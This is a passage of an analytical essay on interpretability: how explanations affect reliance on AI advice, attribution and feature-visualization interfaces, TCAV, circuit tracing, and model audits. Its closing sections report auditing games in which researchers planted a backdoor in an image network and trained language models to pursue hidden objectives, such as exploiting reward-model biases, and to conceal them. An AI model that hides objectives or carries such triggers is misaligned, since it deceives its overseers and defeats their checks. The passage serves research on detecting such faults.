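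Even a gain in accuracy isn't necessarily good news. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, or written explanations, or both. If $x$ is the share of correct advice that people follow and $y$ is the share of incorrect advice that they override, their accuracy is

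$$A = 0.75\,x + 0.25\,y$$

Suppose people agree with the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. If $x$ rises by 10 percentage points and $y$ falls by 10, accuracy rises by 5 points, even though people are no better at spotting mistakes.

From the plainest interface to the most complete one, $x$ rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, $y$ fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. A participant who accepted every piece of advice without reading anything would have scored 75%.

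The written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of incorrect advice that people overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to count as evidence of over-reliance. Showing the two separate assessments was riskier. When the assessments agreed, people who could see them overrode only 25.0% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% among people who could not. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

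They suggest this is because the explanations described how the AI reached its advice but gave people no further evidence about the car. That seems plausible, and it means the result may not apply to every user. A doctor who sees a saliency map can look at the highlighted part of the lung and form an opinion about it. But Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who could see how a model made its predictions were sometimes less likely to notice large errors, because they focused on the model's reasoning and neglected the case.

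*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes 74 studies and finds that, on average, people and AI together do not outperform the better of the two alone. Results were relatively better in studies that told participants the outcome after each decision, and studies that also gave explanations tended to find that the combination did outperform both. Other differences between the studies could explain this pattern, but it fits DARPA's view that appropriate trust develops with use. Most of the original studies gave people little chance to develop such trust.

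People may also choose not to see an AI's explanations. Harvard D3 describes an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and divided a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one of the borrowers as high risk. Roughly 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. The researcher suggests that explanations could raise questions of fairness that participants would rather avoid.

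European law gives people in the borrowers' position some rights. Since 2018 the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has entitled people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions that affect them. The AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI systems, but the Act's main duties for such systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. These explanations are meant for accountability, since a rejected applicant never has to rely on the system but does need to know whether there are grounds to contest the decision.

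### Trust without looking inside

If explanations add so little to people's decisions, perhaps trust doesn't depend on them. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. On this account, people always trust a model to do something in particular, which Shen calls a contract. The contract might be to detect pneumonia with a certain accuracy in a certain hospital. How trustworthy the model is depends on a probability:

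$$P(\text{the model fulfils the contract} \mid \text{evidence about its behaviour})$$

Evidence that a model can be trusted can come from running it and looking at the results. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with new pacemakers check their pulse by hand for a while and gradually stop worrying. Shen concludes that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. A transparent model may be weak, and explanations raise a further question of trust if nobody knows whether they are accurate. In Shen's view, people need only the ability to run the model whenever they like, on whatever inputs they like.

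This develops LeCun's view that people should concentrate on how machines behave, and it is hard to fault in the doctor's case. A doctor who knows that a classifier has been right about 98 of the last 100 similar patients has good reason to rely on it, and the reliance experiments suggest that an explanation might not improve the doctor's judgment much.

The case is weaker for the reviewer, because being able to run a model on any input doesn't reveal which inputs to try. Somebody who tested the two text classifiers only on held-out posts would have kept preferring the worse one, whereas the explanations pointed to the better one without any web pages. Shen could fairly respond that the web pages proved the explanations right, so evidence about behaviour settled the question. But somebody has to think of the decisive test. A reviewer can check whether the pneumonia classifier relies on the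 metal marker by painting the marker out of some X-rays and running the model again, but has no reason to do so without knowing about the marker.

Shen concedes that interpretability can reduce the data needed to judge a model, and that it can help when people haven't fully specified what they want from it. The second concession is a large one because it comes close to the premise of the article's argument about feedback. Shen would still rather work on stating those wishes in computable terms than give up and inspect the model. How realistic that is probably depends on the case. A hospital can define diagnostic accuracy well enough, but a complete definition of fair treatment would be harder.

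### How DARPA's approach compares with the article's

DARPA's program and the article began from much the same complaint, so it would be unfair to contrast them as if one were about pleasing users and the other about controlling AI. DARPA expected breakthroughs to come from the right combination of machine learning and human-computer interaction. It encouraged researchers in the two fields to talk to each other and asked each development team to build the model and the interface together. Olah and his co-authors later criticized the same two communities for making too little use of each other's work.

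A team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons with concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could generate the explanation that something was a bicycle because it had both. The article also translates activations into something readable, but it labels neurons with pictures instead of words.

DARPA's teams also worked on oversight, though they didn't necessarily call it that. Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas were developing an interface to let users debug a model. Oregon State University's team designed its tools for test pilots doing acceptance tests, and hoped the tools would make flaws in an agent's decisions easier to find. Someone who can reject a system after finding such flaws is overseeing it in the full sense of the word.

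"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" differs from DARPA's program mainly in its intended readers and its lack of reported user testing. The article's displays are for people who want to study the network itself, while DARPA's explanations are for people who use a system for work such as sorting through video footage or planning missions, and who shouldn't need to know what a channel is. The article reports no user study, but DARPA required its teams to test their explanations on people. This allowed the teams to find out when an explanation didn't work, as the team at Charles River Analytics did.

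But a good explanation can also score badly on a test of task performance. If an explanation alerts the doctor to the metal marker, the doctor may start to overrule outputs that are mostly correct in that hospital, and make worse diagnoses. An evaluator who looked only at the diagnoses would conclude that the explanation did harm, even though it exposed the fault the reviewer most needs to know about. DARPA's mental-model measures could still detect the explanation's benefit, provided somebody asked the doctor about the classifier's weaknesses.

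## How the interfaces explain a single classification

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes a photograph of a puppy next to a kitten. GoogLeNet has a label for each animal, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", and either would be a fair answer. The article opens with an interface for comparing the two labels. Pictures first show what the network's channels respond to, attribution then selects the channels that mattered to the two labels, and a heatmap shows where in the photograph a chosen channel fired.

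### Pictures in place of neuron numbers

The interface uses the layer mixed4d. For a position on the puppy's ear, this layer produces 528 activations, each from a detector identified only by a number. Olah and his co-authors replace these identifying numbers with pictures and call the result a semantic dictionary.

Building a semantic dictionary starts with making a feature visualization of every channel in the layer, which takes a few hours on a graphics processor but only has to be done once per network. The program then runs the photograph through the network, sorts the activations at the chosen position by size, and puts each channel's picture next to its activation. Many of the pictures look like familiar things, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. The version that readers can run themselves shows only the four strongest channels at each position, less than 1% of the channels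 in the layer.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* extends the same idea to the whole photograph with a grid of pictures, one for each position. Each picture represents the combination of channels that fired there, and its size reflects how strongly the network responded. Readers can follow the progression from edges to parts of objects within this photograph by comparing grids for successive layers.

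Olah and his co-authors warn against replacing the pictures with words, even where an obvious word exists. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors. They seem to differ in the length and droop of the ears and in what surrounds them, and the label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Some familiar sights have no good name, like the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn categories that no human language has a word for.

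This argument holds for a researcher who wants to know exactly what a channel detects. But people will name the pictures anyway, and each viewer has to choose the names. Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives "the floppy ear detector fired" as an example of what the display lets people see. Two viewers could name the same picture differently, and the article itself has no data on how often that happens. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis to a patient will also eventually need words.

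### From what fired to what mattered

The dictionary sorts channels by how strongly they fired, but edges and textures in the background activate many of the same detectors as those on the animals. The interface therefore needs attribution to identify the activity that affected the label.

Let $a_{ijk}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $S_c$ be the score for class $c$ before the softmax. The article estimates the neuron's contribution to that class as its activation times the gradient of the score:

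$$A^{c}_{ijk} = a_{ijk}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{ijk}}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. If the score were a straight-line function of the activation, the product of the gradient and the activation would be exactly the amount the score would lose if the detector's activation fell to zero.

Suppose three channels in mixed4d each fire at a single position. All the figures in this table are invented.

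| Channel | Activation | Gradient, Labrador | Gradient, tiger cat | Contribution, Labrador | Contribution, tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 3 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| Pointed ear | 2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| Grass texture | 8 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

A semantic dictionary that covered all three would put the grass first, since it has the largest activation. But the grass adds almost nothing to either score, and the same amount to both, so it can't explain why one label beat the other. The floppy ear raises the score for "Labrador retriever" by 1.5 and lowers the score for "tiger cat" by 0.6. The interface scores each channel by its "net evidence", presumably the difference between its two contributions, which is 2.1 for the floppy ear. Because the softmax converts differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, turning off this detector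 would divide the Labrador's odds against the tiger cat by $e^{2.1}$, or about 8, if the straight-line estimate held for a change that large.

Simonyan and colleagues also use a gradient in their saliency maps, but they take it with respect to the pixels and keep only its size. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a detector no credit unless it fired, however sensitive the score is to it. Keeping the sign lets the display show evidence against a label, such as the pointed ear's −0.6 for the Labrador.

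The rule is more accurate for layers close to the output. GoogLeNet computes its scores as weighted sums of the averaged channels in its last hidden layer, so the contributions from that layer add up to the score exactly, apart from a constant. Several layers lie between mixed4d and the scores, and detectors can interact in them in ways that a linear rule can't capture. Olah and his co-authors didn't think their choice of rule mattered much for demonstrating the interfaces, because a better one could replace it without changing the display.

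### By position, by channel and between layers

Mixed4d has far too many neurons to list, so the interfaces add up their contributions. They do this in two ways:

$$A^{c}_{ij} = \sum_{k} A^{c}_{ijk} \qquad\qquad A^{c}_{k} = \sum_{i,j} A^{c}_{ijk}$$

The sum on the left runs over all channels and gives attribution by position. It measures how much a patch of the photograph contributed through everything the layer detected there. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computes it for all 1,000 labels, then uses dimensionality reduction to compress the 1,000 values at each position so that a single map can display them. When the reader hovers over a position, a legend lists the labels that position supports most. A position on the puppy's head might support several breeds of dog.

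In GoogLeNet's pooling steps, the whole gradient goes to the largest value in each neighbourhood, which fills these maps with noise and checkerboard patterns. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" instead shares the gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations, and cancels out the checkerboards. Readers therefore see a smoother map than the exact gradient would produce.

The sum on the right runs over all positions and gives attribution by channel, which the interface uses to compare "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat". It shows pictures of the channels that mattered most to these labels. Hovering over a picture overlays a heatmap of that channel's activations on the photograph, so the reader can check whether the floppy-ear channel fired on the puppy's ears or on something else, such as a fold in a blanket.

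However, the heatmap shows activation, not contribution. If the floppy-ear channel fired on both the puppy and the kitten, the reader would see two bright areas but not know which one had raised the Labrador's score. Olah and his co-authors acknowledge that both sums can lose important information, so they group neurons in a way that fits the particular photograph.

The same rule also works between hidden layers. In place of a class score, one takes the gradient of a later neuron's activation $b$, so that the earlier neuron's contribution to it is

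$$a\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial a}$$

In another of the interfaces, clicking a channel shows the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later channels it supported most. A reader could in principle trace the label back to the floppy-ear detector, and from there to the curves and textures that activated it. Ordinary saliency maps don't show these intermediate steps, since they connect a label directly to the pixels.

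### The case against saliency maps

Olah and his co-authors had two objections to ordinary saliency maps. First, they doubted that a decision should be attributed to pixels. A pixel's meaning depends heavily on its neighbours, a change in brightness or contrast alters every pixel even though the image still shows the same thing, and no single pixel has much to do with a label such as "Labrador". Second, they thought the maps made a poor interface, partly because each map covers only one label and partly because the maps leave out the hidden layers.

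Some of these problems are easy to fix without a new technique. Anyone can put a map for "Labrador retriever" next to one for "tiger cat", and LIME had already replaced single pixels with patches. Leaving out hidden layers is more serious. The Class Activation Mapping method did apply attribution to a hidden layer, but its users read the result as a heatmap on the original photograph. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, this wasted the chance to describe what the layer had detected at each point.

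The article includes no evidence that saliency maps mislead people, but *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, provides some. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In some sets of photographs the caption always named the right object, and in others it was often a random word. They trained a network on each set, then tested it on photographs without captions. A network that still did well must have been relying mostly on the picture.

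The researchers then recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them saliency maps from one of two such networks. Participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer as in a right one, or nearly so.

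This is a poor result for saliency maps, though it comes from two networks, two kinds of map and participants recruited online. It doesn't show that any other display would have worked better. Kim and colleagues developed an alternative that gave the right answer in the same setting, but they computed its scores themselves and didn't test whether participants could read them. They didn't show participants a semantic dictionary either.

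### Concepts the user chooses

Their alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), lets the user start with a concept and measures how much it influences a class. By contrast, the program behind the Labrador interface picks the channels, and the user works out what they mean.

To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The program runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and fits a flat boundary that separates the two sets. The direction at right angles to this boundary, $v$, points from "not striped" to "striped". For each photograph of a zebra, the program then calculates how the class score would respond to a small step in that direction:

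$$D(x) = \nabla_{a} S_c \cdot v$$

Here $\nabla_a S_c$ is the list of gradients that the article also uses. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $D(x)$ is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose scores did not consistently differ from one half.

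Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on GoogLeNet and other networks. As expected, red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra", but the concept "female" was also highly relevant to "apron". Using only thirty pictures per concept from a search engine, they confirmed that arms mattered to "dumbbell", which Mordvintsev and colleagues had noticed in a generated image two years earlier.

TCAV has an advantage for users like the hospital doctor, because they can ask about a medical concept without knowing what a channel is. One of its stated goals was to require little or no expertise in machine learning. The researchers applied it to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and consulted a medical expert about the results. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that the model was giving weight to a kind of aneurysm more typical of moderate cases. The expert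 said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance at the mild grade.

TCAV requires the user to think of the concept first, so it could help a reviewer confirm a suspicion about the pneumonia classifier's metal marker but not form one. The article's interface could show the marker channel without the reviewer looking for it, provided that a single channel detects the marker and the reviewer recognizes the marker from the channel's picture. TCAV also describes a whole class, so it can show that floppy ears generally matter to "Labrador retriever" but not that they determined how the model classified this puppy.

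### Who could use the explanation

The article reports no user study, so it has no direct evidence of who could follow its interfaces. It says that hundreds of channels could overwhelm users, but doesn't describe what those users know or want. To follow the Labrador example, a reader has to know what layers and channels are, accept a synthetic picture as a description of a channel, and distinguish activation from attribution. This is easy for a machine learning researcher but would be difficult for a doctor with little time between patients.

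Satyanarayan, who co-wrote the article, returned to the question in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021). He and his co-authors observed that many interpretability methods come without a description of the intended user and often make most sense to the people who build them. In reviewing how researchers evaluate such methods, they found that the most popular approach is to show example outputs that illustrate what the technique can do, without testing it with people. They cite the article as an example of this approach.

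Suresh and colleagues proposed describing people by what they know and, separately, by what they need. Knowledge can be formal (e.g. from textbooks), instrumental (e.g. from using tools), or personal (e.g. from lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A doctor may have all three kinds of medical knowledge but none about machine learning, so "non-expert" would be a bad description.

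Needs come at three levels:

- The long-term goals are to understand the model and to build trust in it.
- Seven objectives serve these goals. People may want to improve a model, check that it complies with regulations, decide how to act on an output, justify that action to others, find out how a system uses their data, learn about a subject, or contest a decision.
- Five tasks serve the objectives. They include judging whether a single prediction is reliable, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, and finding out how different factors influence the output.

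The Labrador interface is well suited to finding out how different factors influence an output. It is less useful for judging whether a single prediction is reliable, which is what the doctor most needs to know. A reader learns that floppy ears counted in favour of the Labrador, but not how often GoogLeNet is right when floppy ears determine the classification.

Suresh and colleagues' framework also makes it harder to divide people into users and overseers. They criticize role-based categories for mixing up what people know with what they need. Patients and doctors may want to correct a model, and an auditor without a developer's training may want detail about single cases. This is a fair objection to sorting people by role, but deciding whether to act on an output still requires different evidence from deciding whether the model should be in use.

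When they applied the framework to 58 papers on interpretability, they found that 26 had the goal of building trust, but only 5 included the task of judging whether a given prediction was reliable. The sample wasn't random, since they had looked for papers that discussed users. Still, much of this literature seems to have been concerned with trust in general, and much less with helping people judge which outputs to trust.

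The framework offers advice on testing but doesn't prescribe when to use a saliency map or a feature visualization. Researchers can compare similar techniques on single tasks, but for a larger system they should see whether people achieve an objective, and learn by observing and talking to them. For the Labrador interface, researchers might give people a photograph that GoogLeNet misclassified and watch whether they can work out why and suggest a fix.

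### Attribution graphs in language models

Olah and his co-author Shan Carter later worked at Anthropic on similar explanations for language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The method produces an attribution graph, which traces some of the steps that led from one prompt to one token.

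Single neurons in language models typically respond to several unrelated things, so a dictionary of neurons would be hard to read. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model. It reproduces the output of the neurons using up to 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time, and many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. In the graph, an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

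$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the rate at which the input to $t$ rises with it. This has the same form as the article's rule. Ameisen and colleagues arranged the calculation so that, for a given prompt, the direct effects between features really are straight lines. Attribution is then exact for the substitute, but the substitute is only an approximation of the model. In tests on a smaller model, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original for 50% of the prompts, which excluded those the original found easy. For a single prompt the researchers can add corrections that make the outputs match, but they can't interpret the corrections.

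When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the real model by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, which changed the output to "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" reports no comparable test, such as suppressing the floppy-ear detector to see whether the model still classifies the puppy as a Labrador.

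A raw graph can have millions of arrows. An automatic step typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. Researchers then label features in words and group related ones by hand. Lindsey and colleagues call the brief labels very rough and say they miss considerable detail, much as the article predicted. The graphs also don't show why the model moves information from one part of a prompt to another.

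The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. When it works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments.

Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use without an interactive display, and they count their own display among their most important contributions. That supports the article's main argument about interfaces. But the display is for researchers and takes time to learn. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025), Anthropic announced software for making such graphs of models whose weights are public, and a website, Neuronpedia, for exploring the graphs. People outside the company could then trace a model's answers if they had the training and an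 hour or two for each answer.

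## How far the interfaces support an audit of a model

An hour or two per answer is a long time for a reviewer who has to check a whole model. Olah and his co-authors had faced the same problem with GoogLeNet. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the many minor channels would take "hours of human auditing", apparently for just one photograph, and an audit also has to cover photographs that nobody has looked at yet.

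### Sorting neurons into groups

The article's solution is to show people fewer, larger units. Adding up a layer's activations by position or by channel loses too much information, such as whether the floppy-ear detector fired on the puppy's ears. Listing every neuron loses nothing, but the layer mixed4d has 103,488 neurons. Many neurons fire together and many others hardly fire at all, so a short description might still capture most of the layer's activity.

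Matrix factorization is a way of finding one. The program flattens the layer's 14-by-14-by-528 cube into a matrix $A$, with a row for each of the $14 \times 14 = 196$ positions and a column for each of the 528 channels. It then searches for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to $A$:

$$A \approx WH, \qquad \min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \; \sum_{i,k} \Big( A_{ik} - \sum_{g} W_{ig} H_{gk} \Big)^2$$

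With six groups, $W$ is 196 by 6 and $H$ is 6 by 528, so their product has the same shape as $A$. Together they contain 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the 103,488 in $A$.

Each group $g$ has a column in $W$ and a row in $H$. The column shows where in the photograph the group is active, and the row gives the weight of each channel in the group. The interface can draw a feature visualization for this weighted combination of channels, as it does for a single channel. In a photograph of a Labrador on a lawn, one group might cover the ears, another the rest of the fur, and another the grass.

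Activations in GoogLeNet are never negative, and the program keeps $W$ and $H$ non-negative too, so groups can't cancel each other out. This makes the approximation slightly worse for a given number of groups. In the experience of Olah and his co-authors, the groups seem more independent and easier to understand, though they don't report measuring this.

### Choosing what to factorize

The purpose of the interface determines which matrix the program should factorize. Activations describe what the network detected, gradients describe what would change its output, and attributions describe what caused the output it gave. A designer can also balance the three.

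The choice could decide whether a reviewer notices the metal marker in the hospital's X-rays. Suppose the pneumonia classifier has a layer with only four positions and three channels, and these (invented) activations for one patient:

| Position | Cloudy patch | Bone edge | Metal marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Right lung | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Collarbone | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Corner | 0 | 0 | 1 |

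If the program can use only two groups, it does best by reproducing the first three rows exactly and replacing the last with zeros. The squared activations add up to 35, and zeroing the last row loses only 1 of that total. The reviewer sees one group for the lungs and one for the collarbone, but nothing in the corner.

Now suppose the score for pneumonia rises by 0.2 for each unit of "cloudy patch", by 3 for each unit of "metal marker", and not at all for "bone edge". The attributions are then 0.8 and 0.4 for the two lungs and 3 for the corner. Two groups can reproduce these attributions perfectly, and the marker's group is the larger one. Gradients could reveal the marker channel even in an X-ray that has no marker, because they measure how the score would change if the detector fired.

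A reviewer looking for faults would usually want gradients or attributions. But both can be negative, so non-negative factorization can't be applied to them directly. The article mentions workarounds, though the groups in its single-layer display are designed to prioritize activations.

Another display connects groups across several layers. If the program found the groups in each layer separately, they might not fit together, since an early group might contribute a little to every later one. To avoid this, the program first divides each activation among the later groups in proportion to its attribution to them, then factorizes the result. Olah and his co-authors weren't confident this was the best method and expected later work to replace it.

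### A grammar of interfaces

The groups are one part of a more general scheme, which the article calls a grammar. Every element of an interface has some content, such as activations or attribution, and a style of presentation. The content belongs to one or more layers of the network, which the designer has broken up into units of some kind. Operations then filter or transform it. Several of the displays described so far fit into a table:

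| Interface | Content | Style | Layer and units | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Attribution | Heatmap | Input, by pixel | None |
| Semantic dictionary | Activations | Feature visualizations | Hidden layer, by neuron | Sort by activation |
| Labrador and tiger cat | Activations and attribution | Feature visualizations and a heatmap | Mixed4d, by channel | Filter by attribution, show the heatmap on hovering |
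| Neuron groups | Activations | Feature visualizations | Hidden layer, by group | Factorize |

A designer can use the grammar to look for untried combinations, but it is less help in deciding which would make a good audit. Each interface in the table displays the activations or attributions of only one photograph.

The article proposes two extensions that would help with this. One adds the training examples as a further layer. In 2017, Koh and Liang published a method for estimating how much each training example influenced a given output. Olah and his co-authors imagined applying it to hidden layers, to find which training photographs did most to make the floppy-ear detectors fire or count in favour of "Labrador retriever". A reviewer who had found the marker channel could use such a display to trace it back to the X-rays of bedridden patients.

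The other extension is to compare models. A developer might want to see how a network changes during training or after transfer to a new task. If the hospital had already approved one version of its classifier, the reviewer could concentrate on what changed in the next. But channel 300 in one network does not correspond to channel 300 in another, so the program would first have to find the most similar neurons in each.

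### One photograph at a time

The program computes a new set of groups for each photograph, and the article says reusing them would not be effective. The six groups for one X-ray therefore don't show what the classifier does with the next one. Spending one minute on the groups for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take a reviewer 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

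The reviewer could look at a random sample instead. If a fault affects a proportion $p$ of images, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a fault affects one image in a thousand, a reviewer needs to examine about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected image. The reviewer also has to recognize the fault, and the grouping may have discarded the relevant channel. Even a perfect reviewer would learn nothing about kinds of images that the collection doesn't contain.

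A single image can prove that a model has a fault, but many images that reveal nothing unusual are only weak evidence that it has no others. Olah and his co-authors didn't claim otherwise, and they called for techniques with "broader coverage of model behavior". They thought combinations of channels that keep the same meaning across a whole dataset could be especially useful for studying many examples.

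### Summaries of whole classes

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) built *SUMMIT*, a tool that summarizes what GoogLeNet does with an entire class of images. They had noticed that users tire of single-image explanations after a handful, and must compare many by hand to find what a class has in common.

Hohman and colleagues' program goes through all 1.2 million images. For each one, it records the largest activation of every channel in a layer, sorts the channels by this value, and marks the strongest until they account for 3% of the total. It then adds up the marks for all images of a class to find which channels most often fire strongly. The program also counts which channels in one layer contribute most to which channels in the next. A ranking algorithm takes about 30 seconds per class to select the most important channels and connections. The user sees a diagram of feature visualizations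 joined by lines. Hohman and colleagues called this an attribution graph, but it describes a whole class rather than a single input, as Anthropic's later attribution graphs do.

GoogLeNet accurately classifies tench, a yellow-brown fish, but the graph for "tench" includes a channel that detects hands holding a fish, with inputs from channels for "person", "fish" and "scales". Presumably many of the training photographs show anglers with their catch. Similarly, visualizations of dumbbells in 2015 included arms.

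Summit makes an audit of GoogLeNet more feasible. At ten minutes per graph, a reviewer could read all 1,000 in about a month. However, Summit selects detectors by counting how many of a class's images they fire strongly in, which favours common features. A detector that fires strongly in only 2% of the images is likely to be left out of the graph, even if it determines the label in all of those images. Activation atlases can hide rare cases in a similar way because they average activations from many images into one map.

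The counts also measure how often channels fire and feed into one another, not how much they affect the label. To find out how much the hands matter to "tench", somebody would have to cover them and run the network again.

### Planting a fault

It is hard to tell how good an audit is if nobody knows what faults the model has, so Olah's team at OpenAI planted some. Hubinger describes this "auditing game", and his 2019 account of Olah's views puts auditing first among the benefits of interpretability. One researcher modifies a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at any errors. The aim was for researchers to catch problems reliably with the tools, without having to "get lucky".

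The article's photograph of a puppy and a kitten would reveal this fault immediately, but only by luck. A photograph of a dog alone would look normal in every interface. GoogLeNet's 1,000 labels form 499,500 pairs, so testing a photograph for each pair is hardly practical, and the rules exclude it anyway.

Summit would probably not reveal the fault either, because it builds the graph for "rifle" from photographs of rifles, and few of these contain both a dog and a cat. An auditor would do better to start from the label and trace which channels raise its score in any photograph. Hubinger doesn't report how well anyone played.

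In 2025, Anthropic held a larger game with a language model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers first trained it on documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including one for recipes with chocolate and one against advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors had to discover this hidden objective.

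*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people took part and three succeeded. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively. He was by then the head of Anthropic, and he also set the company a goal of being able to detect most model problems reliably through interpretability by 2027.

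But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, say that success at this task had depended crucially on access to the training data, which included documents describing the biases the model was exploiting. Auditors of an ordinary model can't count on finding such explicit documents.

### AI agents as auditors

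People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave the work to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They also used the agents to help audit models such as Claude 4.

Some of these agents had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could find the hidden objective when the autoencoder's own training data included the documents about the Oxford study, but failed otherwise. The autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way of searching the training data.

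Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a different tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first describes an activation vector $h$ in a few short passages of text, and the second must reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions turn out to be readable, partly because the first model starts with some training in writing summaries.

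Agents that had this tool and could talk to the target could identify the hidden objective without any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general data didn't reliably help, because it had features for single quirks, such as the chocolate, but none for what the quirks had in common.

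This is probably the best result for interpretability in an auditing game so far, but it depended on the layer. A tool trained on a later layer found no mention of reward models. The agents also didn't discover significantly more of the individual quirks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. That change is bound to favour a tool that provides such evidence.

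Agents also did well with a much simpler method, keyword search of the part of the training data that contained the fictitious documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The new tool gave these agents no further benefit and was almost a distraction.

### Reading activations or asking questions

AuditBench allows a broader comparison because it has many faults instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a language model, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it, which makes 56 models. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

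| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model must continue, written by a helper | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts and collects the replies. The three best tools all use a helper, and none reads the target's activations. Without a helper, the same three techniques worked about as well as ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, and steering the model towards honesty did harm, because its replies often reported faults it didn't have.

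Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average with the models that were easiest to audit. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools. With the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

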